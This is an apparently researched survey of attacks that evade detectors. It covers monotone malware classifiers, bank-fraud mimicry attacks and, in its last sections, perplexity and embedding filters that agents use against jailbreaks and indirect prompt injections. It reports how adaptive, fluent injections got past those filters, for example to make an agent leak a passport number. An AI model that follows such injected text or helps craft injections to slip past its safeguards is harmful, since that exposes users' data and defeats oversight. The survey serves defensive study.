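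In another experiment, the defender trained with only half of the available code fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. Real attackers can always take code from more apps, so a defender should expect a success rate closer to 91.3% than to 9.9%, unless the defender keeps retraining as new material appears.

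Routine updates can also undo the protection. When McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors each month with newly labelled apps, average attack success over three years rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding fresh disguised malware to each update kept it at 0.6%. These attackers did not adapt after their initial training, so the low figures understate how often adaptive attackers would succeed.

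### Detectors whose score cannot fall

A monotone detector's malware score can never fall when features are added. The simplest version is a sum with no negative weights. In the toy example, each benign feature would be worth 0 instead of −0.5, so the malicious file would score 3 however many benign features the attacker adds. Microsoft explains that such a model relies only on malicious features, so an attacker would have to remove some of them to evade it.

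The idea also works for detectors that watch programs run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to execution logs, so that each new line can only raise the estimated probability that a file is malicious. Adding harmless activity to the log therefore cannot lower the score. It did lower the score in several system-call and graph-based monitors.

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove that monotonicity is enough to protect a detector against additive attacks. The proof requires that adding content to a file never lowers the value of any feature, and that raising feature values never lowers the detector's score. Any addition then leaves the score unchanged or raises it, so a file that triggers an alarm will still trigger one afterwards.

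They also prove that monotonicity is necessary, in the sense that every robust detector is equivalent to a transformation of the features followed by a monotone function. This is because adding content can't change a robust detector's verdict from 1 (alarm) to 0 (no alarm). The verdict therefore never falls when content is added, which is the definition of monotone.

A robust detector's score can still fall when content is added, for example from 9 to 5, as long as additions can never push it below the alarm threshold, say 1. The necessity result is therefore weaker than it may sound, because the transformed feature could be just the detector's own verdict. The result describes the form that every robust detector can take, but developers can't use it to determine which features will make a detector accurate.

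The condition on features is easy to break. Many Windows detectors use EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. Some of these features measure how much of a program's readable text each character makes up. An attacker can lower one character's share by adding text made of other characters. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malware samples, limiting each attack to 60 seconds, and found that a monotone network on EMBER features was less robust than an ordinary one.

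| Detector | AUROC | Malware still caught after all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, EMBER features | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotone network, EMBER features | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| Monotone network, 40 hand-picked features | 0.690 | 100% |
| Random forest, 40 hand-picked features | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| Random forest, only EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | 0.952 | 100% |
| ERDALT | 0.930 | 96.0% |

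Gimenez and colleagues' method, ERDALT, learns combinations of features that known attacks cannot lower. For instance, an attacker may be able to replace one Windows function for creating files with an equivalent one. This lowers the count for the original function, but the total for both stays the same. A monotone network then takes the combined features as input.

The random forests in the table, which combine the votes of many decision trees, balanced accuracy and robustness better than ERDALT in these tests. But they are not monotone, so their results show only that eight particular attacks failed within the time limit. The monotone network on hand-picked features is provably robust if the attacker cannot lower those features, but its AUROC is much lower.

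### The price of ignoring benign evidence

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) tested a monotone classifier on more than a million Windows programs. In a test that respected the order in which files appeared, it caught 62% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. This detection rate was about 13% lower than that of a classifier with no restriction on its features.

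The guarantee causes this loss. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious app, plus some others, a monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues found this conflict for 32% of Android malware when the detector recorded only 10,000 selected features.

Some researchers have tried to keep part of the guarantee while losing less accuracy. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) started with a fully monotone network and then relaxed the restriction to regain accuracy. However, relaxing it in the wrong layers can make it useless. When Herzog and colleagues required non-negative weights only in DeepDrebin's final layer, the strongest attack still succeeded every time, because added features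 could cancel malicious ones before that layer. The detector also lost more than half of its F1 score.

### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to reduce this cost. It treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the names of permissions, functions and web addresses, and processes them in four steps:

1. A general-purpose language model from OpenAI turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers.
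2. A small neural network reduces each list to 200 channels.
3. For each channel, MalSets keeps the highest value that any string in the app produces. This is max pooling.
4. A final layer, the monotone head, multiplies each channel by a weight that cannot be negative and adds up the results.

Max pooling alone does not stop the attack. Suppose one channel measures malicious evidence, another measures benign evidence, and the final score is the first minus the second. A malicious app has a malicious channel of 3 and a benign channel of 0, so its score is 3. If the attacker adds a string that raises the benign channel to 2.5, the score drops to 0.5, even though the malicious channel is still 3. A head with no negative weights prevents this because raising a channel can't lower the score.

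The proof takes two lines. Let r(S) be the value of a channel for an app with strings S, and let A be the strings that the attacker adds. Then

r(S ∪ A) = max(r(S), r(A)) ≥ r(S).

Adding strings cannot lower any channel's value, and no weight is negative, so it cannot lower the total. This is true no matter how many strings an attacker adds, even if the attacker knows every detail of the model.

A sum of non-negative channels would also be monotone, but many weak signals in a large benign app could add up to a false alarm. Replacing max pooling with a sum lowered F1 by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

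The language model also lets MalSets use any string. Earlier detectors learn a fixed list of strings and ignore all others, but 85% of the distinct strings in the later apps had never occurred in the training year. Using every string instead of 10,000 features cut the share of malicious apps that look like a subset of a benign one from 32% to 3%.

The tests used 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024. About 10% counted as malware, meaning that at least two antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged them. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on the 2021 apps and updated it every month with labels for the 400 apps it had classified with the least confidence. They reported results for the 30 months starting in July 2022.

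Five attackers could each add up to 100 code fragments to an app, from a collection of 33,280. The table gives the share of detected malware that each attacker got misclassified as benign, averaged over the test period.

| Attacker | DeepDrebin | MalSets without the monotone head | MalSets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds random fragments, knows nothing about the features | 49.5% | 46.9% | 0% |
| Adds random fragments that change the features | 76.8% | 54.1% | 0% |
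| EvadeDroid, keeps a fragment only if the score drops | 99.4% | 71.0% | 0% |
| AdvDroidZero, uses queries to guide its search | 30.2% | 31.7% | 0% |
| APG, has full access and picks the most effective fragment | 100% | 96.5% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the proof, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software was implemented correctly. Older monotone detectors also scored zero. MalSets' detection rate when nobody is attacking it is more informative.

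MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4, about a fifth lower than the 48.1 scored by the version without the monotone head. It still did much better than the best older monotone detector, which has the same guarantee and scored 23.9. Two detectors without the guarantee did better than MalSets on unmodified apps (DRMD scored 43.6 and TIF 39.6), although the paper describes MalSets's performance as state of the art. All of these scores are low. For example, a detector that caught 38.4% of malware, with 38.4% of its alarms correct, would have an F1 score of 38.4. The zero evasion rate covers only the malware that MalSets detects in the first place.

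Whether the guarantee is worth the trade-off depends on how common attacks are and how quickly the defender learns from them. When APG disguised the malware and none of it entered the training data, the F1 of the version without the monotone head fell from 48.1 to 2.3. When disguised malware did enter the monthly updates, that version reached 36.7, close to the 38.4 that MalSets kept throughout. The version without the head reached only 30.3 against an attacker who kept adding code until the app was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling.

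### Removal, obfuscation and bounded guarantees

The guarantee for MalSets holds only if every string from the original malware remains after the attack. An attacker can lower the score by removing a suspicious string or by obfuscating the code so that the software no longer extracts it. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that both are feasible and leave them out of scope. The encoding trick against PDFRate was an attack of this kind, since the malicious objects remained in the file but the detector no longer recognised their names. Monotonicity also does not prevent poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, for example by planting malicious features in benign apps.

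Other certified detectors cover changes to a file's raw bytes, including some changes other than additions. They use randomised smoothing, which bases the verdict on many randomly altered copies of a file. If the verdict is stable enough across the copies, a proof guarantees that no edit below a certain size can change it. But malware authors have little reason to keep their edits small, because nobody looks at the bytes of a program, as Gimenez and colleagues point out. They add that smoothing significantly reduced accuracy on Windows malware.

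Suspicious content is even easier to remove from text. In 2008, Jorgensen and colleagues defended spam filters by splitting each email into segments and judging them separately, so that good words in one segment could not hide spam in another. Herzog and colleagues note that a spammer could still add good words to the segment that contained the spam. A detector that scored each word separately and used the highest score would prevent this, but a spammer could still replace the suspicious words.

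## Bank and card fraud detection

A fraudster with a stolen card or a hijacked bank account controls much less of what a detector inspects than a malware author, who controls nearly everything in the file. The bank compares each payment with earlier payments that the fraudster did not make and often cannot see. A suspicious payment can also lead the bank to block the card, which limits how many attempts the fraudster gets. Both obstacles make it harder to imitate legitimate payments, but neither helps much if the detector is weak.

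### How a system scores a payment

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of feature. Raw features describe the payment itself, such as its amount, the brand of the card and the merchant's country. Aggregated features combine the payment with earlier ones. They can draw on the card's history, such as the number of payments in the past hour or the total over 30 days, or on the merchant's history, such as the number of recent frauds at the same payment terminal.

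Suppose two customers each send €900 to someone they have never paid before. One usually sends about €1,000 and the other about €50. The raw features of the two payments may be identical, and only the aggregated features show that the second customer's payment is unusual.

Hand-written rules and a learned model then check the payment. In the system Lunghi and colleagues describe, a payment passes only if both accept it. Human investigators review the most suspicious payments, but a bank typically has enough staff to inspect only about 1% of them.

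BankSealer, which an Italian bank has used for online transfers, is an anomaly detector that builds a separate profile for each customer. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, give its main formula:

anomaly score = Σ wᵢ · log(1 / fᵢ)

Here fᵢ measures how common the payment's value for feature i is in the customer's past, with 1 for the most common value, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose BankSealer used only amount and time of day, with equal weights. The customer usually sends about €200, most often in the afternoon and a tenth as often at night. A €200 payment at night would score 0.5 × log 1 + 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15. BankSealer multiplies this score by the amount, so the payment's risk is about 230.

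A second profile limits the customer's total spending and number of payments, which helps catch a series of small thefts. Each limit is the customer's average plus one standard deviation. For customers with little history, BankSealer also uses the profiles of similar customers.

BankSealer uses separate profiles for the same purpose as ProvAgent uses a separate model of each program. In one test, malware on the customer's computer redirected a transfer to a different domestic account. When analysts reviewed the riskiest 1% of payments, separate profiles caught 45% of these frauds, while a single profile for the whole bank caught 18%.

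### What a fraudster controls, knows and cannot see

Lunghi and colleagues assume that a card fraudster controls features such as the amount, knows some fixed facts about the card, and cannot see the card's or the merchant's history. They also assume that the fraudster may know how the system computes its features but not the trained model's exact weights.

In a bank transfer, the fraudster has even less choice because the money must reach an account they can use. The recipient is therefore close to a conserved feature, and is usually new to the customer. However, honest customers also pay new recipients, so a new recipient alone is not enough to identify fraud. BankSealer caught 81% of redirected transfers when the recipient was abroad and 45% when the recipient was in the same country.

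### Mimicry attacks on BankSealer

In their 2018 study, Carminati and colleagues used 718,927 transfers by 92,653 customers of a large Italian bank. The bank knew of no frauds in the data, so the researchers added artificial ones. Their attacker knew how the fraud detector BankSealer worked and could see the customer's past payments through malware on the customer's device. The attacker chose amounts and times to steal as much as possible while keeping each payment's predicted risk below a target.

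When the attacker made about 100 such payments, analysts who reviewed the 1% of all payments that BankSealer ranked riskiest caught about 20% of the frauds against customers with enough history. They caught all of these frauds by reviewing the riskiest 5%, about 3,000 payments. The attacker had aimed for much lower positions in the ranking, so the attacker's predictions of BankSealer's scores must have been poor. When customers with little history were included, analysts had to review 11% of payments to find every fraud.

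*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested BankSealer and five other detectors on 470,801 transactions from 2014 and 2015. Each attacker built a stand-in for the bank's detector and made only the payments that the stand-in accepted. The table shows the share of these payments that also got past the bank's detector, which flagged the riskiest 1%. The three figures in each cell are for plans to make, per victim, 20 payments of €2,500, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000.

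| What the attacker knows | BankSealer | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| An older dataset from the same bank and one month of the victim's payments | 95 / 81 / 75% | 63 / 60 / 62% |
| The data used to train the detector, but not its features or model | 94 / 82 / 75% | 57 / 57 / 59% |
| How the detector computes its features, an older dataset and one month of the victim's payments | not tested | 65 / 52 / 65% |
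| Everything | 100% | 100% |

Carminati and colleagues did not test the third attacker on BankSealer because its specialised features did not fit their stand-in model.

Mimicry explains only part of BankSealer's high evasion rates. On validation data, BankSealer caught only 11.5% of artificial frauds that were not designed to evade it. It used the bank's own settings, which mainly treated foreign transactions as suspicious, and the attackers connected from domestic addresses. The random forest is a better test of mimicry because it caught 96% of the frauds in the validation data. It caught only about 40% of the payments by the attacker in the first row.

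Partial knowledge of the detector made little difference, but complete knowledge let the attacker test every payment on an exact copy and evade detection completely. With the €10,000 plan, the copy of BankSealer rejected 78% of the planned payments, so this attacker stole €3.5 million in total. The attacker in the first row took more risks and stole €5.7 million.

### Why the attackers needed the victim's history

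A fraudster submits a single payment, but the detector scores features that combine it with the customer's earlier payments. A €500 transfer may be ordinary at the start of the month but push the customer's monthly total above its usual level at the end. A fraudster who cannot see the earlier payments cannot calculate which applies.

The inverse mapping problem from malware detection also applies to fraud detection. An attacker who sets the aggregated features directly may produce impossible values, such as a total of €500 from zero payments. In the 2020 study, one month of a victim's payment history was enough for the attack. That was an average of 18 payments per victim, among customers who made more than five payments a month.

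The attacker would need malware on the victim's device or access to the account to get this history. Lunghi and colleagues argue that this is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, which limits how many people a fraudster can attack. The history of a merchant's terminal is even harder to get, but the attackers of BankSealer did not need it because BankSealer does not use terminal histories.

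### How fraud differs from attacks on image classifiers

FRAUD-RLA tests attacks by fraudsters who lack this history. In its threat model, a fraudster cannot practice first, because every probe is a real transaction that may get the card blocked. Someone attacking an image classifier, by contrast, can often try many versions before using one.

The second difference is that no human looks at most payments, which helps the fraudster. Researchers usually require an altered image to look unchanged to a person, but a payment can look strange to a person and still succeed if the automatic checks accept it.

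Lunghi and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker had no past transactions and saw only the system's decision on each new one. They compared it with a mimicry attack that copied the statistics of genuine transactions. They ran both attacks against two systems, one with a random forest and one with a neural network, each of which also had a rule that rejected unusually extreme values. The table gives average success over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, with the best mimicry result in brackets.

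| Data and features the attacker controls | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated card payments, all features | 15 / 37 / 75% (86%) | 72 / 86 / 89% (90%) |
| Simulated card payments, no card or terminal history | 24 / 25 / 28% (26%) | 80 / 93 / 97% (33%) |
| Real anonymised payments, all features | 87 / 90 / 91% (99%) | 87 / 90 / 93% (94%) |
| Real anonymised payments, a quarter of features | 46 / 57 / 64% (34%) | 88 / 94 / 96% (26%) |

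Hiding the history protected the random forest well on the simulated payments. The model already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attack's 28% success rate is only a modest increase. The neural network caught almost the same share of ordinary frauds but did little to stop the attack. Testing only on ordinary frauds would not have revealed this difference.

The third dataset contained artificial points grouped into clusters, in three versions of increasing difficulty. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the features, the average success rate over 4,000 attempts was 3%, 7% and 61% against the random forest, and 96%, 88% and 87% against the neural network.

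These rates do not predict success against a bank. Lunghi and colleagues balanced the datasets, so frauds were far more common than in real life. For the real payments, they chose at random which features the attacker controlled, because the published data conceals what most of the features mean. They also say FRAUD-RLA is not an immediate threat to any real system, partly because it does not handle features such as categories or limits on how often a card can pay.

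### When hidden features help

Features that an attacker cannot change protect a detector only if the detector relies on them. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attacker who had full access to a neural network and could make small changes to each record. It measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many frauds a detector catches and how many of its alarms are real. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of frauds in the data.

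| Data | No attack | Attacker can change any feature | Attacker can change only realistic features | Same limited attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Loan defaults | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

For online payments, limiting the attacker to realistic changes removed almost all the damage. The limit made no difference for loans, because borrowers supply much of the information the model relies on, such as their income and the purpose of the loan. Loan default is a different problem from payment fraud, but a payment detector that relied mainly on the amount and time would have the same weakness.

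The loan data also shows how a test can make a detector look safer than it is. When Zeng and colleagues generated attacks freely and then discarded impossible records, an average of only 3.7 successful attacks remained. By contrast, 2,832 succeeded when they enforced the loan-payment formula during the attack and limited it to realistic features.

Adversarial training was the strongest defence tested on the neural network. However, the network was trained and tested with the same type of attack, and malware detectors hardened this way often failed against unfamiliar attacks. The result also does not cover decision-tree models, which are common in fraud detection. A simpler defence, which replaced extreme values with less extreme ones before scoring, gave no reliable benefit. Lunghi and colleagues are studying another approach, which trains a detector to rely first on features the attacker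 cannot control or see.

Purchase history also protects some customers better than others. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) studied more than three million purchases by over 500,000 users of a real shopping platform. It tested attacks on an anomaly detector that examined sequences of ten purchases. The attacker monitored hijacked accounts and trained a stand-in detector of the same design. The real detector missed between 92% and 98% of the disguised purchases. The attacker stole 30% more by choosing the users whose habits made fraud hardest to spot. A platform could identify the same users and require extra authentication from them or lower their alarm thresholds.

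### The cost of each attempt

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, note that stolen cards cost money and that automatic checks limit how often a fraudster can use each one. An attacker who needs many attempts to learn what the system accepts may therefore run out of cards. An attacker who can test planted text on a private copy of an AI agent doesn't have to pay for stolen cards.

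Blocking a card after each rejected payment is a strong defence only if the detector rejects fraud attempts often. FRAUD-RLA's results give a rough idea of how many cards an attacker would lose. On simulated payments, an attacker who controlled every feature succeeded in 15% of the first 300 attempts against the random forest. If each rejection blocked a card, the attacker would lose about 255 cards for 45 successful frauds. Against the neural network, the same attacker would lose about 84 cards for 216 successes.

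Detection also depends on how many payments the fraudster needs. In the 2020 study, when the attacker had an older dataset, the random forest caught at least one payment in 93% of the attacks that aimed for 20 payments per victim and in 68% of those that aimed for five. BankSealer caught only 6% of the same 20-payment attacks and 26% of the five-payment ones.

Feedback in real systems is also slow and unclear. A bank may accept a payment and block the card only after an investigator reviews the payment, so the fraudster may not know which payment caused the block. FRAUD-RLA's attacker saw the outcome of each attempt immediately, which probably made learning easier than it would be in practice.

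### Retraining

Banks retrain their detectors because customers' habits change. Retraining can also make an attacker's knowledge of the detector out of date, especially if a shortage of cards forces the attacker to learn slowly. A fast attacker may finish before the bank next retrains the detector.

Retraining also creates a weakness, because frauds that the detector accepts as legitimate can enter its next set of training data, as Ventura explains in a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues develop poisoning attacks of this kind and study countermeasures.

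Lunghi and colleagues argued in 2023 that poisoning a large payment system would be difficult because each fraudster adds so few of its transactions, but they noted that retraining can give recent payments extra influence. A profile of one customer probably gets less protection from data volume, since it may rest on only a few dozen payments.

### Few studies and little real data

In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues found few studies of attacks on fraud detectors, and banks' need for confidentiality still limits what researchers can test. Both BankSealer evaluations used artificial frauds and data from a single bank, so the 2020 study could not show whether a stand-in model trained on one bank's data would work against another bank. Carminati and colleagues also warn that the 2020 study may underestimate real detectors, since banks have more data and can retrain regularly.

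Public data has a different problem, which is that it can hide the original payment details. FRAUD-RLA, FraudBench and *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) all use the same set of about 285,000 European card payments from two days in 2013. To protect customers, its publishers replaced most of the original features with 28 mathematical combinations of them. Fok and colleagues altered these combinations directly, which reduced the share of frauds that a simple model caught from 92% to 56%. In their example, the purchase amount changed by only €2.20, but all 28 combinations changed too. A fraudster cannot edit the combinations directly, and the published data does not show whether any real payment could produce those changes.

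The dataset also contains only 492 frauds. FraudBench used a tenth of the data and kept a fifth of that for testing, so each test had about ten frauds, too few to compare defences precisely.

There is little evidence that criminals use these methods. In 2018, Carminati and colleagues knew of no banking malware that could carry out their mimicry attack. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters did not seem to adapt their first payment to the cardholder's habits. Banks therefore have to decide how many more honest payments they are willing to block, or ordinary frauds they are willing to miss, to protect against an attack that may still be rare.

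## Perplexity filters on text that agents read

When an agent reads an email from a stranger, a safeguard has no earlier messages from that sender to compare it with, but it can compare the email with ordinary language. A perplexity filter does this with a language model, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The filter scores text by how badly the model predicts it and flags text with a high score. A small open model can compute the score, which makes this the simplest anomaly detector for text.

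For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

The formula averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, reverses the sign and then undoes the logarithm. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10, as though each token were picked from ten equally likely options.

### Whole documents and short windows

A filter that averages over a whole text can miss a short strange passage. Suppose an email has 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10 and 20 strange ones with a perplexity of 1,000. The average base-10 logarithm of these perplexities is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the perplexity of the whole email is 10^1.2, or about 16. A filter with a threshold of 100 would let it through.

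A windowed filter cuts the text into short pieces and uses the highest perplexity score among them. A 20-token window that covers exactly the strange passage scores 1,000, and one that covers half of it scores 100. Adding ordinary text after the passage does not change either score, so windows prevent the kind of dilution that defeated StreamSpot. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which screens product descriptions for attempts to manipulate AI-generated rankings, uses 10-token windows for this reason.

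### The gibberish attacks of 2023

Researchers proposed perplexity filters in response to an attack on chatbots that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Their program searches for a string of tokens that makes a chatbot comply with a forbidden request when added to it. This is a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. The search doesn't select for readability, so its strings usually look like gibberish.

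Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with this program and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. Some harmless prompts scored even higher, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. On test data, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people.

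*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested an attacker who knew about the filter. Plain and windowed filters had both caught nearly all the original strings. When the search also aimed for low perplexity, its strings almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the strings worked hardly better than the request alone. The best variant succeeded 52% of the time without a filter and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. Jain and colleagues allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations. They attributed the result to the weakness of existing search programs and left open whether better ones would appear.

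### Why fluent instructions pass

Perplexity measures how predictable the words are, not whose instruction they express, so an attacker's request can score the same as a colleague's. One method of searching for attacks produced gibberish as a by-product, but attacks don't have to contain it.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the filter on emails read by Google's Gemini 1.5. Of the three attack programs they used, Beam Search produces gibberish, while TAP and Actor Critic produce natural language. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign emails, the filter caught 75% of the gibberish attacks on one version of the model and 69% on another, but none of the natural-language attacks on either.

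They then tried to make Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number through a calendar tool. The attacker could query the model repeatedly and, for some attacks, see or estimate its output probabilities. The table shows the success rate of each program's best injection on 500 test cases.

| Attack program | No defence | Filter on, static attack | Filter on, adaptive attack | Queries for the adaptive attack |
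|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% | 1,080 |
| Actor Critic (natural language) | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% | 6,120 |
| Beam Search (gibberish) | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% | 50,075 |

Beam Search probably did well here because the table counts only its best string. A filter that catches most gibberish still fails if one effective string gets through and the attacker can reuse it. The filter reduced the success of the static Actor Critic attack, although Shi and colleagues had expected it to help only against Beam Search.

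Two of the adaptive attacks did worse than the static ones. Shi and colleagues suspect the defended model gave the search programs a poor signal. A real attacker could just use the static version, so 62.4% doesn't measure how well the filter works against TAP. The tests also left out the other safeguards Google puts around the public version of Gemini.

Attackers can write fluent prompts without a search program. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and ran them against six open models. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 trials, although nobody had adapted the prompts to evade it. The trials used jailbreaks rather than injections, but the filter would have the same difficulty with an injection written in ordinary prose.

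### Planted documents that are too fluent

Some agents search a collection of documents and read the closest matches, so an attacker may plant a document in the collection. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity as a way to detect planted documents that language models had written to spoil a system's answers. The AUROC was 0.548 for one collection of encyclopedia-style questions and answers and 0.760 for another. In the first, the perplexity of clean documents varied so much that the planted ones fell well inside its range. Clean documents averaged 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while planted ones clustered around 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1.

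In a third collection, about finance, the planted documents were more fluent than the clean ones, and the filter missed them all. A defender could filter out text with unusually low perplexity instead, but that would also remove some of the most reliable legitimate passages.

Even a large difference in average perplexity may be easy to remove. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), 100 malicious documents had an average perplexity of 154.1, compared with 46.6 for 100 clean ones. A trivial change that kept the malicious instruction intact lowered the malicious documents' perplexity below the clean average.

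The attack in *Someone Hid It* (2026) altered existing documents and raised the perplexity of every one. A defender who had the originals could have noticed the increase, but one without them would have had to pick out the altered documents from about 50,000 others by their perplexity. None scored higher than the highest-scoring natural document, and most ranked outside the top 100.

Agents also read descriptions of the tools they can use. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) added seven malicious descriptions to collections of 199 and 9,650 benign ones, and both the plain and the windowed filter missed most of the malicious ones. Researchers still use the filter as a baseline, as in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026).

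### Eight defences against adaptive attacks

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested perplexity filtering and seven other defences. Two of the seven were also detectors, one a fine-tuned classifier and the other a language model that gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a tool output contained an attack. Four changed the agent's input, by warning it about injections, marking off tool outputs, repeating the user's request after them, or paraphrasing the external text. The last trained the agent to ignore injections.

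Zhan and colleagues tested two agents on 100 of the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected text meant to make an agent cause direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, or steal private data. One agent ran on Vicuna-7B, a small open model that followed written directions for using tools, and the other ran on Llama3-8B, which had been trained to use tools. Without any defence, the original injections succeeded in 56% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent.

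The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, and needed about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip to prepare each adversarial string. The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence tested. The tests covered eight defences on the Vicuna agent and six on the Llama agent, whose fixed format ruled out the other two.

For the perplexity filter, Zhan and colleagues compared strings from an ordinary search with strings from a search that kept the text readable:

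| Agent | Gibberish strings, filter on | Readable strings, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |

The filter flagged 65% of the gibberish attacks but only about 1% of the readable ones. Jain and colleagues had found that low perplexity greatly weakened an attack, but by 2025 a different search method could produce attacks that were both low in perplexity and effective in this setting.

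The filter also flagged none of the original injections, which contained no added string. This was guaranteed, because Zhan and colleagues had set the threshold at the highest perplexity among those same tool outputs. A lower threshold might have caught some, but with more false alarms. The filter scored each tool output as a whole, so the result does not show how a windowed filter would have performed.

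The other detectors failed too. The fine-tuned classifier's detection rate fell from 61% to 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. Strings generally worked best against the defence they were prepared for.

The adaptive attacks succeeded less often when the agent had more to read. On 16 cases from AgentDojo, another benchmark, tool use raised the average context length from 1,033 tokens to 3,823, and the attacks succeeded in 31% of cases against the language-model detector and 44% against the written warning. Zhan and colleagues did not include the perplexity filter in that test. They also did not combine defences, measure false alarms, or test attackers with less access. The two agents ran on small models that are now old, so the rates are weak evidence of what a current agent would do, though the filter's failure to detect readable attacks does not depend on the agent.

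### False alarms on code and foreign languages

Plenty of harmless text is hard to predict. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores for computer code, mathematics, misspelled English, odd symbols and words in other languages, especially in very short prompts. Shi and colleagues also list web addresses. A table of order numbers would probably score high too, because the text before an order number doesn't reveal its digits.

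Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of machine-written text, found that GPT-2 gave weaker and less stable probability estimates for languages other than English. An email in Finnish could therefore look anomalous just because GPT-2 was trained on little Finnish.

Jain and colleagues measured false alarms on ordinary instructions to a chatbot. Across five scoring models, the plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% of them. The windowed filter averaged 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. At 8.9%, nearly every task with 50 benign tool outputs would have at least one flagged. Because of these false alarms, Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged text to another defence instead of discarding it.

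A defender can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but one threshold may not suit every kind of content. Shi and colleagues chose their threshold using emails, where a 20-token window worked best. Their 1% false-positive rate applies to those emails, and the rate could be much higher for an agent that reads source code.

### Anomaly scores from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. *DiFA* (2026) describes the usual detector as two steps: a language model computes an embedding for each document, then a standard anomaly detector looks for unusual ones. One simple score, used in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), is

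d(x) = 1 − cos(eₓ, ē)

Here eₓ is the document's embedding, ē is the average embedding of the collection, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. In a collection of recipes, a tax form would score high, but a recipe with one malicious sentence would probably score low because most of it is still a recipe.

Embeddings capture topic better than some other differences in meaning. In *Text-ADBench* (2025), embedding-based detectors beat language models prompted to find anomalies on most tasks, but did worse on two sets of film reviews where the anomaly was a change of sentiment. An injection that fits an email's topic poses a similar problem, because its embedding may be nearly the same as that of a legitimate request.

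Some methods instead check whether a prompt has been changed. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) measures the distance between a prompt with an injection and its clean version, but a stranger's email usually has no clean version to compare against.

Most adaptive tests of embedding scores use search collections, where an attacker often plants several documents about the same question. *CleanBase* (2026) looks for groups of documents that are suspiciously similar. When the attacker had a language model paraphrase the documents, CleanBase missed 20% of them on average. An attacker with full access, who could measure similarity with the detector's own embedding model, raised the miss rate to 96%. In most cases, the adapted documents were less effective as attacks even with no detector in place.

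*Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) tested a similar score at a 1% false-positive rate. The score caught every document in a simple attack, but an adaptive attacker could vary the documents enough to pass and still fill all the top search results. A group score doesn't help against a single malicious email.

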